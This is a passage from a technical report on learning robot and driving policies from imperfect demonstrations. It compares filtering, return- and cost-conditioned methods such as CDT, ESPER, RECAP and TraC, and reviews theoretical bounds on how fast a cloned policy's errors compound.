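| Decision Transformer with a cost label | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |

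CDT earned more reward than the safe clone on every task. The largest gain, from 32.7 to 63.6, was on a task where a drone flies between two boundaries. CDT also used more of its allowance for safety violations, so some of the extra reward probably came from driving or flying closer to the limit.

The full CDT also samples its actions from a distribution. When Liu and colleagues made it pick a single action each time, the average cost rose to 4.55, although one car task accounted for most of that. They suggest that a policy that wrongly rates an unfamiliar action as safe will keep repeating it unless it sometimes samples another.

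CDT did less well on the larger DSRL benchmark. Gong and colleagues report average costs of 1.06 in SafetyGymnasium and 1.04 in BulletSafetyGym, both slightly over the limit, while cloning safe data stayed under it. The BulletSafetyGym results cover all five of the original tasks, but they also include three more and are averaged over three cost limits. Both methods exceeded the limit on several individual tasks. In the driving tasks, CDT's average cost was 0.80 and its average reward was more than double the safe clone's, but Gong and colleagues attribute that high reward to two tasks on which CDT was unsafe.

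On this evidence, a developer who needs to stay under a limit with some margin would do better to clone the safe trajectories. CDT is more attractive if she needs the extra reward or expects the limit to change. Unlike filtering, CDT also requires the robot to measure its rewards and costs while it works so that the targets can be updated.

### Good results that came from luck

An outcome depends on what the demonstrator did and how the world responded. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a game with three actions to show how badly a return label can conflate the two. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. Each action appears in a third of the recordings.

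One of the gambles pays exactly 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its other outcomes must average −6. Suppose a developer requests a return of 1. Of the recordings that returned 1, two thirds took the certain payment and one third won this gamble. The policy copies those proportions, and its average return is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5)\approx -0.17$$

The developer requested a return of 1 and got an average of −0.17, even though an action that always returns 1 was available. More data wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. If she instead filtered the data to keep only the recordings that returned 1 and cloned those, she would get the same policy and the same average. The filtered data would contain all of the gamble's wins and none of its losses.

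Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on the game, and it averaged −0.02. An algorithm that estimates the average value of each action learned to take the certain payment every time.

Keeping only the windy-road drives that never touched the edge also selects for luck, because no gust hit those drives. As Russo (2026) writes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, a policy that imitates successful actions "cannot re-create the luck".

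Paster and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. With unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy can reliably achieve a requested outcome z only if

$$p(s_t \mid \text{past states and actions})=p(s_t \mid \text{past states and actions},\ z)$$

Selecting the trajectories that reached z must not change how the world appears to respond to the demonstrator. A request never to touch the edge violates this condition, because selecting for it lowers the apparent chance of a gust from 1 percent to zero.

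The same problem can make a policy more dangerous than the people it copies. Suppose half the drivers on a road overtake on a blind bend, which saves them two minutes but causes a crash once in a thousand attempts. If the developer requests a safe arrival, the policy still overtakes 49.97 percent of the time, because nearly all the drivers who overtook arrived safely. If she requests a safe arrival two minutes early, every matching drive includes overtaking, so the policy always overtakes and crashes twice as often as the original drivers.

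Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their analysis assumes that a policy can reliably reproduce any trajectory in the dataset. They also tested CDT on one drone task after relabeling between 0.1 and 2 percent of the high-cost trajectories as safe and high-reward. With two remedies, each tested at five levels of relabeling, CDT stayed within the cost limit in nine of the ten cases. This suggests that a little luck is tolerable, but one remedy deletes trajectories with unusual combinations of reward and cost. On the windy road, more than a third of the drives never met a gust, so they wouldn't look unusual.

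### Averaging out the luck

Paster and colleagues' solution, called ESPER, groups trajectories in which the agent behaved similarly and labels each trajectory with its group's average return. The network that sorts them is trained to form groups that help predict the agent's actions but not how the world responded, so winning and losing gambles should end up together. The gamble from the example gets a label of −2.5 whether it won or lost.

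ESPER took the certain payment every time in the gambling game. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, it scored 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, while return-conditioned cloning scored 0.80. In the number puzzle 2048, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57. These results show that the choice of label matters when outcomes are uncertain, though they come from games and don't measure safety.

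This approach gives a developer a strong reason to keep the crashes. If she averages the outcomes of all the drives that overtook on the blind bend, the label reflects the one in a thousand that crashed. Deleting the crashes first would make overtaking look perfectly safe. However, she would need thousands of such drives to estimate a risk this small, and a rarer disaster might not appear in the data at all.

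### When the requested return is reliable

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of the developer's request. They assume unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and they require three conditions:

1. At least a fraction α of the recordings from each starting state achieved the requested return.
2. At every step, the world behaves predictably except with probability at most ε.
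3. The target falls by the reward received at each step, as it does in CDT.

For an episode of H steps, the average shortfall is then at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

On the windy road, a perfect score is 100 steps in the lane center, and 36.6 percent of drives achieved it. For the theorem to guarantee an average shortfall of no more than 10 steps, ε would have to be about 0.0002, or one unpredictable step in 4,700, but the road has a gust in one step out of 100. The theorem's bound is a worst case, so a policy could do much better, but it gives no useful assurance for a road like this one.

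One of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples shows that a developer can request too high a return. One action always returns 0.99. The other returns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. If the developer requests 1, the policy always takes the second action, because the first has never returned 1, and its average return is only 0.01. Requesting 0.99 would make the policy take the first action instead.

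In other cases, no requested return makes the policy choose the best action reliably. Suppose the good action yields a return of 1 with probability 0.99 but appears in only 1 percent of the recordings, and the bad action yields 1 with probability 0.01 and appears in the other 99 percent. Each action then accounts for half of the recordings with a return of 1, so a policy asked for that return picks each action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, far above the demonstrators' 0.02 but about half the best possible.

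With limited data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues require a stricter form of the first condition, in which the dataset includes, for every state, recordings that achieved the return requested there. Labeling trajectories can preserve recoveries that a filter would delete, but a dataset in which nobody recovered from the road edge doesn't meet this condition, whatever labels the developer adds.

A return-conditioned policy can need an enormous amount of data even in a perfectly predictable world. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe an example with four states, where the better opening action leads to a state in which the demonstrator took the rewarding action only a tenth of the time. To learn the better opening, the policy needs on the order of 10^(H/2) trajectories, where H is the number of steps in an episode, or about ten billion when H is 20. Each label covers a whole trajectory, so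 the policy can't combine a good beginning from one trajectory with a good ending from another.

### Why conditioning on success still helps

These are failures to find the best possible policy. But Russo proves that if success is a yes-or-no outcome and the conditioning is exact, the new policy succeeds at least as often as the behavior it was trained on.

He also shows how large the improvement is. In any state, the relative gain from choosing the next action this way equals

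$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the success rate across actions}}{\text{average success rate}}\right)^2$$

where both quantities weight each action by how often the demonstrators took it. In the earlier example of turning firmly or gently at the edge, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the average is 0.9, so the relative gain is (0.1/0.9)², or 1.2 percent. That matches the rise from 90 to 91.1 percent. A policy that always turned firmly would escape 95 percent of the time, so the label captures less than a quarter of the available gain.

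Conditioning on success is especially slow to increase the use of rare skills. If one escape attempt in a hundred used a technique that always worked and the others worked half the time, conditioning on success would raise the technique's share from 1 percent to only about 2 percent. A developer could improve the policy further by letting it drive, labeling the new outcomes and repeating the process, but the policy would have to get into danger again.

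By Russo's result, the gain also equals a measure of how much the policy has changed, so a developer can estimate it by comparing the old and new policies on recorded states, without running either. If the two policies hardly differ, the labels have contributed very little.

The guarantee depends on the right definition of success. Russo gives an example with 100 actions, of which 99 have volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliably yields about 0.9. Counting only fairly high rewards as successes helps the policy find the reliable action. If the threshold is too high, the policy selects volatile actions that occasionally yield even more, and average performance falls below that of the original behavior. The request for an early arrival caused trouble on the blind bend in the same way. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors from limited data or an imperfect network, which are likely to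 be largest in the rare states where recovery matters most.

### Labeling actions instead of whole episodes

A developer can avoid some of these problems by judging each action separately. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, did this on real robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method called RECAP, which keeps demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human takeovers:

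1. Let the robot attempt the task, with a person sometimes taking over, and mark each episode as a success or a failure.
2. Train a network to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain before success. Failed episodes get a large penalty.
3. Use these predictions to estimate each action's advantage.
4. Train the policy on all the data, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra text input.
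5. Set the input to positive when the robot works, and repeat the process with its new attempts.

The advantage at step t compares the predicted value V before and after the next N steps:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Here o_t is what the robot observes, and r_k is −1 for each step before the end. Suppose the robot is 300 steps from finishing when a cup slips, and 50 steps later it is 400 steps from finishing. The advantage is −50 − 400 + 300, or −150. If a person then spends 50 steps fixing the grip, leaving 250 steps to go, the advantage of her actions is −50 − 250 + 400, or +100.

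The slip and the recovery therefore get opposite labels within the same episode. For unsafe trajectories, this is much better than giving the whole drive a single label. It works only if the value network assigns a lower value once the cup has slipped. If the network's estimates depended mainly on how close the gripper was to the cup, it could label the recovery as negative because the gripper moves away.

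RECAP avoids that risk for human takeovers by always labeling them positive, so a clumsy rescue gets the same label as a skilled one. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they also warn that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent quality.

Advantage labels also reduce the effect of luck without removing it. The value network learns from many episodes, so its prediction at step t + N averages over what might happen later. But chance events during those N steps still raise or lower the action's estimated advantage.

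Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. After the model learned from its own attempts and the human takeovers, its successes per hour more than doubled on espresso and the harder laundry task, and its failures fell by about half. Success rates reached at least 90 percent on everything except the harder laundry task.

They also compared RECAP with a softer form of filtering, which gives low-advantage actions little weight. Trained on the same robot data, that method succeeded reasonably often on simple laundry but worked much more slowly than RECAP. This is good evidence for labels over filters, although some of the difference may have come from pre-training, because the filtered policy started from a model that hadn't been pre-trained with advantage labels.

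In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a layout that often caused the earlier policy to fold it incorrectly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human takeovers, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. The robot learned to avoid a particular mistake, which is different from learning to fix a shirt it has already folded badly.

None of these results measures safety separately. Spilling the coffee or dropping the part that holds the grounds counted as a failure, so the labels discouraged both. But apart from the penalty for failure, the reward depends only on time. If a robot saves a few seconds by swinging its arm close to a person and nothing goes wrong, the action could get a positive label.

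### Learning what to avoid

RECAP never sets the policy's label input to negative when the robot is running, so the policy learns from bad actions without being pushed directly away from them. TraC, by Gong and colleagues, does push the policy away from undesirable trajectories, by lowering their scores.

Simply training a clone to make bad actions less likely is unstable. If the probability of an action falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its logarithm falls from −4.6 to −9.2, and it can keep falling without limit. Training could therefore keep improving its objective by suppressing actions the clone already almost never takes. TraC prevents this by passing each trajectory's score through a function that levels off, so lowering an already low score improves the objective very little.

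Training a policy to avoid an action doesn't show it what to do instead. A driver near a guard rail shouldn't hold the wheel straight, but could still brake, turn gently or swerve violently. TraC has to learn the right response from the desirable trajectories, which include recoveries only if the cost limit is high enough to allow them.

TraC may even discourage some safe recoveries, because its undesirable set can include the safe trajectories with the lowest rewards. A trajectory in which a driver slows down to steer back from the edge may well be one of them. Gong and colleagues varied how many of these trajectories they included on two tasks. Including none gave the lowest cost on one task. On the other, a driving task, including more lowered both cost and reward. A developer who cares about recovery could reasonably leave these trajectories out of the undesirable set.

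### Joining pieces of different trajectories

The most ambitious way to use unsafe data is to combine a recovery from one trajectory with a safe ending from another. Suppose one driver steers back from the edge and crashes a minute later for an unrelated reason, while a second driver passes through the same point in the lane and finishes the drive safely. Together, the two drives show a complete route from the edge to safety, which neither shows alone.

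Dynamic programming algorithms can make this connection. They estimate each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, so the second driver's safe arrival raises the value of the point where the two drives meet. That in turn raises the value of the steering that led the first driver there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that these algorithms only need the individual moves to appear in the data, while a return-conditioned policy needs whole trajectories with the requested return.

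This makes these algorithms better suited in principle to learning how to leave danger, but the ones Liu and colleagues tested were often unsafe. On the five running and circling tasks, one algorithm averaged a cost of 2.67 and exceeded the limit every time. Another stayed within the limit on three tasks but had costs of 9.67 and 4.28 on the two drone tasks.

Liu and colleagues blame errors in the estimated costs. If an algorithm underestimates every reward by the same amount, it still ranks the actions correctly. But costs have to stay under a fixed safety limit, so underestimating them can let an unsafe policy pass. With a limit of 10, a policy whose true cost is 12 would pass if the algorithm estimated it at 9. Such errors are probably hardest to avoid in dangerous states with few recordings.

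Liu and colleagues measured cost over whole episodes, as did Gong and colleagues. A policy can lower that cost by staying away from the boundary or by returning quickly after crossing it. To separate the two, a developer could start each policy just outside the boundary and count how often it returns, much as Ge and colleagues did when they started their robot in failed states.

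## How fast a cloned policy's errors grow

A developer deciding what to delete needs to know how often a clone strays from the states in its training data. In some theoretical settings, small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, while in others the length makes no difference. These results differ mainly because theorists make different assumptions about the actions, the policy and the data.

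### From one wrong action to a lost episode

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the best-known bound on how fast these errors grow. Suppose a driver always acts the same way in the same state, and an imitator picks a different action in a fraction ε of the states the driver visits. Each of the H steps in an episode carries a penalty between 0 and 1.

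Until its first wrong action, the imitator has done exactly what the driver would have done, so it is still in states she visits. The chance that it goes wrong at some point is therefore at most ε added up over H steps, or εH. After that, it could be anywhere, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which comes to at most H. The average extra cost is therefore at most

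$$\epsilon H\times H=\epsilon H^2$$

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, εH² is 10. If each wrong action affected only the step on which it happened, the errors would add up to εH, or 0.1. εH is also an upper bound on δ in the total variation argument for filtering, which is why δ can grow with episode length.

The first mistake usually comes partway through an episode, so the imitator rarely pays for all H steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a more exact sum for an imitator that is completely lost after its first mistake:

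$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)$$

Each term is the chance that the first mistake comes at step t, multiplied by the number of steps left. For the same ε and H, the sum is about 4.9. If the episode lasts 1,000 steps, the sum rises to about 368, compared with 1 if the errors merely added up.

The bound is much lower when mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the imitator's extra cost is then at most uεH. With u = 3, the bound is 0.3 instead of 10. On a wide, empty road u is small, but beside a cliff it can be as large as H, which makes the bound εH² again.

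In this bound, however, ε is the error rate in the states the imitator itself visits, which DAgger's labels are meant to reduce. A clone trained only on clean driving could have a very low error rate in the driver's states and a high one at the road edge. The bound would then give little reassurance, even if the driver could easily have recovered from there.

### More recordings, or an expert to ask

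A developer doesn't choose ε directly. She chooses how many recordings to collect, so Rajaraman and colleagues rewrote the bound in terms of N, the number of recorded episodes. They assume that the world has a limited number of states, |S|, and that the clone copies the expert's action in every state it has seen. It can then go wrong only in states that no recording visited, and the average chance of meeting one is at most about |S|/N. Putting this in place of ε gives an extra cost of at most about

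$$\frac{|S|H^2}{N}$$

if the expert is deterministic, meaning that she always takes the same action in a given state. An episode twice as long therefore needs four times as many recordings for the same guarantee.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if the learner acts for N episodes and asks the expert what to do in each state it reaches. In states it never reached during training, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads.

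DAgger is still useful when u is small, because the uεH bound still applies. The worst case allows mistakes that the policy can't recover from within the episode, and expert advice about what to do next helps little after such a mistake.

The result also doesn't show that cloning usually fails this badly. Ross and Bagnell illustrated their bound with a policy that makes errors at rate ε and whose total error grows quadratically with the length of the task. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning would actually learn that task perfectly from a single recording.

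A learner with an exact model of how the world responds to each action can do better. Rajaraman and colleagues' method copies the expert in the states she visited. In other states, it uses the model to choose actions so that the learner visits states in about the same proportions as the expert did. This replaces H² with H^1.5, which is ten times smaller when H = 100. The result gives some support to using a simulator to fill in missing recoveries, though no simulator of a real road is exact.

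### When longer episodes don't matter

The εH² bound covers the case where every wrong action ruins a different episode. Suppose a clone makes 100 wrong actions in 1,000 drives of 100 steps each, so ε is 0.001. The average cost per drive can reach 10 if the wrong actions fall in 100 different drives and ruin each one, but it is at most 0.1 if they all fall in the same drive.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider how many episodes contain any wrong action. Suppose a developer is choosing among a million candidate policies, one of which is the driver's own policy. A candidate that makes at least one wrong action in 5 percent of drives has a chance of 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion, of matching 500 recorded drives from start to finish. Even among a million candidates, any that matches them all is almost certainly wrong in fewer than 5 percent of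 drives, whether a drive lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

Real training rarely produces an exact match. Foster and colleagues show that the usual log-probability objective for behavior cloning still gives a similar guarantee. With 95 percent probability, the clone's average total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(40\,|\Pi|)}{N}$$

where R is the most reward an episode can give and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With a million candidates and 1,000 recordings, the shortfall is at most 0.14R. The episode length H doesn't appear in the formula, but it drops out completely only under four conditions:

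1. The candidates include the expert's own policy.
2. The expert is deterministic.
3. R doesn't grow with the length of the episode.
4. The set of candidates doesn't become more complex as episodes get longer. This is usually true if the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

The third condition can hold for a harm that happens at most once, such as a crash that ends the drive. It fails if a car loses a point for every step outside its lane. The table shows how the guaranteed shortfall grows with H when the first two conditions hold.

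| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | No growth | H |
| Reward accumulates at every step | H | H² |

The bottom right cell matches Rajaraman and colleagues' result, because they allowed the expert to follow a different rule at each step. Modern policies nearly always share parameters across steps, so the first column is more relevant to them.

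The other two conditions are harder to meet with human demonstrators. People don't always act the same way in the same situation. If their choices affect the outcome, the shortfall generally shrinks with the square root of N, so 100 times as many recordings reduce it by a factor of 10 instead of 100. If reward also accumulates at every step, the number of recordings needed can again grow with H².

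The first condition fails if the driver reacts to something the policy can't observe, such as the tires losing their grip. If even the best candidate policy makes some errors in the states the driver visits, the guarantee generally depends on H again.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on episodes of 50 to 500 steps. For a simulated walking robot, the clone's shortfall stayed about the same as episodes got longer, and for an Atari game it shrank slightly. But the experts in these tests were neural networks with their randomness turned off, and the clones had the same architecture, conditions that a human driver wouldn't meet.

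Foster and colleagues think that practice with an expert can help for other reasons even under the conditions of their theorem. One is that recovering from a mistake can be much easier to learn than avoiding it. In one of their examples, an episode has two steps, and the expert's first action varies in such a complicated way that copying it takes a huge number of recordings. A learner that can consult the expert doesn't need to copy that action well, because it can quickly learn to correct the resulting mistake at the second step.

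### Why steering is harder than choosing from a list

In the results so far, an action is correct only if it matches the expert's exactly. This makes sense for a chess move but not for a steering angle, where 2.01 degrees is practically as good as 2 degrees. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can approximate a smooth steering rule very closely and still almost never match it exactly. Its ε is then 1 under the exact-match standard, which makes the εH² bound too loose to be useful.

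They ask what happens if the learner's actions are only close to the expert's. Their main result concerns stable systems, where the effect of a small push shrinks exponentially over time, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. Its policy has to be "simple", meaning that it varies smoothly, depends only on the current state, and adds the same kind of randomness, if any, in every state.

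Even then, on some tasks the error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error a good learner could achieve on the expert's states. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps and over 17,000 after 200, although the error eventually reaches a ceiling. The result holds for any method of learning from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning with access to the rewards.

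The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In a version with one of their parameters set to 0.2, the state has two numbers, x and y, and the policy adds a control to each, u and v. At each step, system A changes as

$$x_{\text{next}}=1.2x+0.3y+u,\qquad y_{\text{next}}=-0.3x+0.6y+v$$

and system B as

$$x_{\text{next}}=-0.95x+0.3y+u,\qquad y_{\text{next}}=0.6y+v$$

System A's expert uses u = −1.2x − 0.3y and v = 0.3x. System B's expert uses u = 0.95x − 0.3y and v = 0. Each expert brings x to zero in one step.

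Suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. Then x stays at zero, both experts use u = −0.3y and v = 0, and y shrinks by 40 percent a step in both systems. No number of these demonstrations can show which system the learner is in.

It now has to decide how to respond if x is slightly off zero. If it copies the −0.3y and adds some multiple of x, so that u = ax − 0.3y, then x is multiplied at each step by

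$$1.2+a \ \text{ in system A},\qquad a-0.95 \ \text{ in system B}$$

An error in x shrinks in system A only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in system B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of a shrinks errors in both. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which makes errors in either system grow by 7.5 percent a step, or almost 1,400-fold after 100 steps.

A learner that did nothing would be safe, because both systems are stable without control input. In system A, y normally pulls x back toward zero. The learner cancels that pull by copying the expert's −0.3y, but it has not learned what the expert would have done to replace it.

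A learner could tell the two experts apart from one simple recovery demonstration, a recording that starts with x away from zero, because the experts push in opposite directions there.

In the full proof, Simchowitz and colleagues also have to explain how x gets away from zero. They start half the episodes in another region, where the correct first action follows a curve that the learner can only approximate. The expert lands exactly at zero, but the learner lands slightly to one side, and the error then grows.

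They also trained policies on a version of this problem. As training continued, an ordinary cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when run rose. Random actions did worse than the trained policies at first but better later, because the errors from random actions didn't build up.

The result is a worst case, so a cloned policy's errors won't always grow this fast. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, and its shortfall didn't grow between 50 and 500 steps. But developers can't rule out exponential growth just because their robot is stable, the expert is reliable and the training error is small.

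The problem is worse for systems that are unstable without control, such as a pole balanced on a moving cart. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a set of these systems in which the expert keeps each one stable, but the learner's error can still double at every step until it reaches a ceiling. No policy learned only from recordings of the expert avoids this on all of them, even if it has memory or uses randomness.

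### Demonstrations that cover more ground

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out. At each step after the first, the states in the demonstrations have to vary in every direction, with a probability density that doesn't change too abruptly. Only a small share, η, can lie near or beyond the edge of the well-covered region. If the expert's control is also stable and both policies are smooth, the error in use is at most

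$$\text{constant}\times H\times\left(\text{training error}+\sqrt{\eta}\right)$$

The constant depends on the number of dimensions, how quickly the expert's control damps disturbances, and how smooth the policies are. The error can therefore grow with H, but not exponentially, even if the system is unstable without control.

In the two-system example, the demonstrations had no spread in x, so the learner couldn't tell how to correct an error there. A little spread is enough for the guarantee to apply, but only if the training error is small compared with the spread. Narrower data therefore requires a more accurate clone.

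Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, study a practical way to create this variation. The demonstrator performs some episodes normally and others with noise on the controls, as in Codevilla and colleagues' driving data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with half the episodes of each kind, the clone's squared error in use grows at most in proportion to H:

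$$\text{error in use}\le \text{constant}\times\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times\text{training error}$$

Here σ is the size of the noise. The demonstrator must be able to recover from small disturbances, and the system and policies must be smooth, which also limits how large σ can be. Again, the system doesn't have to be stable by itself.

The clone's mistakes and the noise both reach the system through its controls, so they tend to push it in the same directions. The noise therefore doesn't need to push the system in every direction. It moves the system most in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the recordings show the most recoveries where they help the clone most.

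The clean episodes are necessary because noise can shift the demonstrator's average path. A clone trained only on noisy episodes may learn very little about the normal path, and larger noise makes this worse. Training on both kinds of episode lets the developer use larger noise.

Unlike in DART, the noise doesn't have to match the size of the imitator's errors. In the earlier example, the clone settles 10 centimeters off center. Raising the noise from 1 to 5 centimeters would spread the demonstrator's position by about 11 centimeters, so the recordings would include plenty of corrections from 10 centimeters off center.

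In tests on simulated running robots, cloning with noisy recordings performed about as well as DAgger and DART, even though the researchers collected all the data before training. However, the demonstrators were trained programs, which don't tire, unlike Codevilla and colleagues' driver. Zhang and colleagues also warn that adding equal noise to every control may not suit robots doing delicate work.

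### Acting without looking

Zhang and colleagues' other remedy, action chunking, changes the policy but not the demonstrations. The policy outputs a short sequence of actions based on the current state and executes them all before observing the state again.

Carrying out a planned sequence of actions can help in a system that is stable without control. The learner in the two-system example made its errors grow by reacting wrongly to x at every step. While it carries out a planned sequence, it doesn't react to x, so the system's own stability shrinks the error. In system A, the effect of an error then eventually falls by about 10 percent a step.

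Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chunks are long enough, the policy's error in use is at most a constant times its training error, regardless of the episode's length. The chunks can still be fairly short. The learner doesn't need an accurate model of the system, but its policy has to be stable in the model it has implicitly learned. Zhang and colleagues assume this stability and leave open how a developer should ensure it.

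The experiments support the theory. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting a long sequence but using only its first action did not have the same effect. The arm was stable because a separate controller moved it to whatever position the policy requested. On a simulated running robot without this kind of stability, chunking made performance much worse.

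Chunking could therefore reduce a robot arm's need for recovery demonstrations, at least for its own small errors, but it doesn't teach the arm what to do after dropping a cup. Chunking also delays the arm's response to anything unexpected, because the policy can't react until the current chunk ends.

### What this means for deleting near-failures

The researchers behind these theorems assume that the recordings are a fair sample of what one demonstrator does, and none of them studies what happens when some recordings are deleted. It is natural to infer that removing near-failures narrows the spread of the data and so makes fast error growth more likely, but the theorems don't prove this.

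The two-system example shows how this could happen. Suppose a few of the original demonstrations start with nonzero x, and a safety check flags them as deviations. Once the developer deletes them, every remaining demonstration has x = 0, and the learner can no longer distinguish the two systems. Its training error might even fall, because it has fewer kinds of state to learn.

A looser filter might do little harm. On the windy road, the data still covers the edge if the developer drops only the crashes, but not if she drops every drive that touched the edge. A real car can be anywhere between the center and the edge, so even the stricter filter would keep the small corrections that drivers make within the lane. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that these corrections may be enough to stop a clone's own small errors from growing.

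They may not be enough if something outside the policy pushes the car. Simchowitz et al. and Zhang et al. both assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which rules out gusts and icy patches. Their theorems give no guarantee for a clone that is suddenly far from any demonstration, even if it corrects its own errors well.

Filtering also leaves fewer recordings. If the developer keeps only the 366 of the 1,000 windy-road drives that never touched the edge, Foster and colleagues' formula would give an upper limit on the shortfall about 2.7 times as large. Strictly, the formula no longer applies after filtering, because the remaining drives avoided the edge by luck.

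In other cases, the theory supports filtering. If the recordings come from several drivers with different habits, the combined data looks like the work of one unpredictable driver. Filtering by driver to keep only the most consistent one reduces the randomness that slows learning in Foster and colleagues' theorem, and could do so without removing that driver's recoveries.

A developer who wants both careful habits and enough spread could filter the ordinary recordings first, then ask the remaining drivers to record more episodes with noise added to the controls. She would have to exempt the new episodes from the filter, because the noise will sometimes push the car close to the filter's limits.

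## Whether recovery data also teaches the mistake

Adding noise to a driver's controls produces recoveries without teaching the imitator to drift. But in an ordinary recording, the person who corrects an error usually also made it, and behavior cloning copies both the error and the correction.

### Copying the error along with the repair

Suppose a developer has 200 clean recordings of a robot picking up a cup. She adds 50 in which the operator closes the gripper too early, opens it and tries again. The gripper closes too early in 50 of the 250 recordings, so a policy that imitated them exactly would make this mistake in 20 percent of its runs.

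The clone would also fix the mistake as reliably as the operator did, so a mistake with a cup might only waste time. But a car that copies a drift toward the guard rail risks a crash each time, because some recoveries fail.

A less exact clone may average the error and the repair. Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2016), in *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN*, describe such averaging in a task where a robot moves a box diagonally by pushing its short and long sides in either order. A policy trained to minimize squared error averages the two options and pushes the corner. An early grip and its repair also start from almost the same position, but the gripper closes in one and opens in the other, so the average neither closes nor opens it.

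Rahmatizadeh and colleagues used a network that can represent several possible movements without averaging them. They trained it on every demonstration from one user in a simulator, including failed grasps, dropped boxes and tasks the user never completed. The robot learned to retry, so if it missed the box while pushing, for example, it tried again closer to the center. A real arm then completed 80 percent of its pick-and-place trials and 60 percent of its pushing trials.

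A policy trained on unfiltered recordings can learn to correct mistakes. But Rahmatizadeh and colleagues didn't train a policy on clean demonstrations for comparison, or count how many of the robot's mistakes resembled the user's, so their results don't show how much keeping the errors harmed the policy.

### Recovering for the wrong reason

A policy can also learn to respond to something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes (*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, 2019). A network that sees the light can predict braking very well from the recordings, but it learns to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps out. A network with the dashboard hidden drives better, even though it has less information.

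In simulated control tasks and Atari games, policies trained with the demonstrator's previous action as an input needed many more demonstrations than policies trained without it, or failed completely. In Pong, adding this input lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment with the same pattern. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but it covered about half the distance, had more than twice as many human interventions, and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the distance and interventions are better evidence.

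*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the previous action as the misleading cue in many policies with access to history. In the 40-second drive from the start of this report, steering changes little from one tenth of a second to the next, so a policy that repeated its last command would match most of the 400 recorded actions. It would do worst on the few frames it most needs to learn, where the driver looks up and starts to steer back.

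Recovery recordings add another misleading cue, because the demonstrator's failure always comes before the recovery. A policy with memory might learn to reopen the gripper because it has just closed too early, not because the cup is missing. If someone knocked the cup out of its grip, the policy might not respond. De Haan and colleagues didn't test recovery data, so this is an inference from their results. Memory can also help, as in Rahmatizadeh and colleagues' simulated pushing task, where adding it raised the success rate from 15 to 95 percent.

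De Haan and colleagues address this by training a policy that can ignore any chosen set of inputs. They then find the right set to ignore by running versions that ignore different inputs, or by asking an expert about states where those versions disagree. A developer who has only fixed recordings can't run the policy or ask an expert, but she can change what each training episode contains.

### Cutting at the moment of correction

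Hu and colleagues' RaC leaves the robot's own failed actions out of the training data. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, first do something similar, then bring the failures back with labels:

1. Cut each recovery recording where the correction begins, discard the earlier part, and store the rest as a new episode. Train the policy on these episodes and on clean demonstrations.
2. Train a second network on successful recordings to judge, from the video so far, how much of the task is complete. Use it to estimate the progress V in recordings that ended in failure.
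3. Return to the uncut recordings and label each step. Successes and corrections get 1, and the errors before corrections get 0. Step t of a failed recording with T steps gets V(1 − t/T)³.
4. Train the policy further on all the recordings, with the label as an extra input. Always set this input to 1 when the robot works.

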